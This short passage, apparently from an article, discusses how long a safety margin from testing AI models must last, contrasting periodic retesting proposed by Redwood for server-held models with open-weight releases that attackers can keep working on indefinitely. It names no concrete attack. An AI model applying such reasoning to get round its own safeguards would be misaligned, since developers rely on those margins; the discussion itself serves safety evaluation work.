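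How long a margin has to last depends on who holds the weights. To account for improving methods, Redwood proposes repeating the tests regularly with the latest tools and tightening the safeguards if the results get worse. That works as long as the model stays on the developer's servers. If the tests are repeated every six months, the margin needs to last six months. Zhang is mainly concerned with developers who publish their weights and can't take them back. Their margin has to cover everything attackers learn to do with the model for as long as anyone keeps a copy, which a tester can't quantify.
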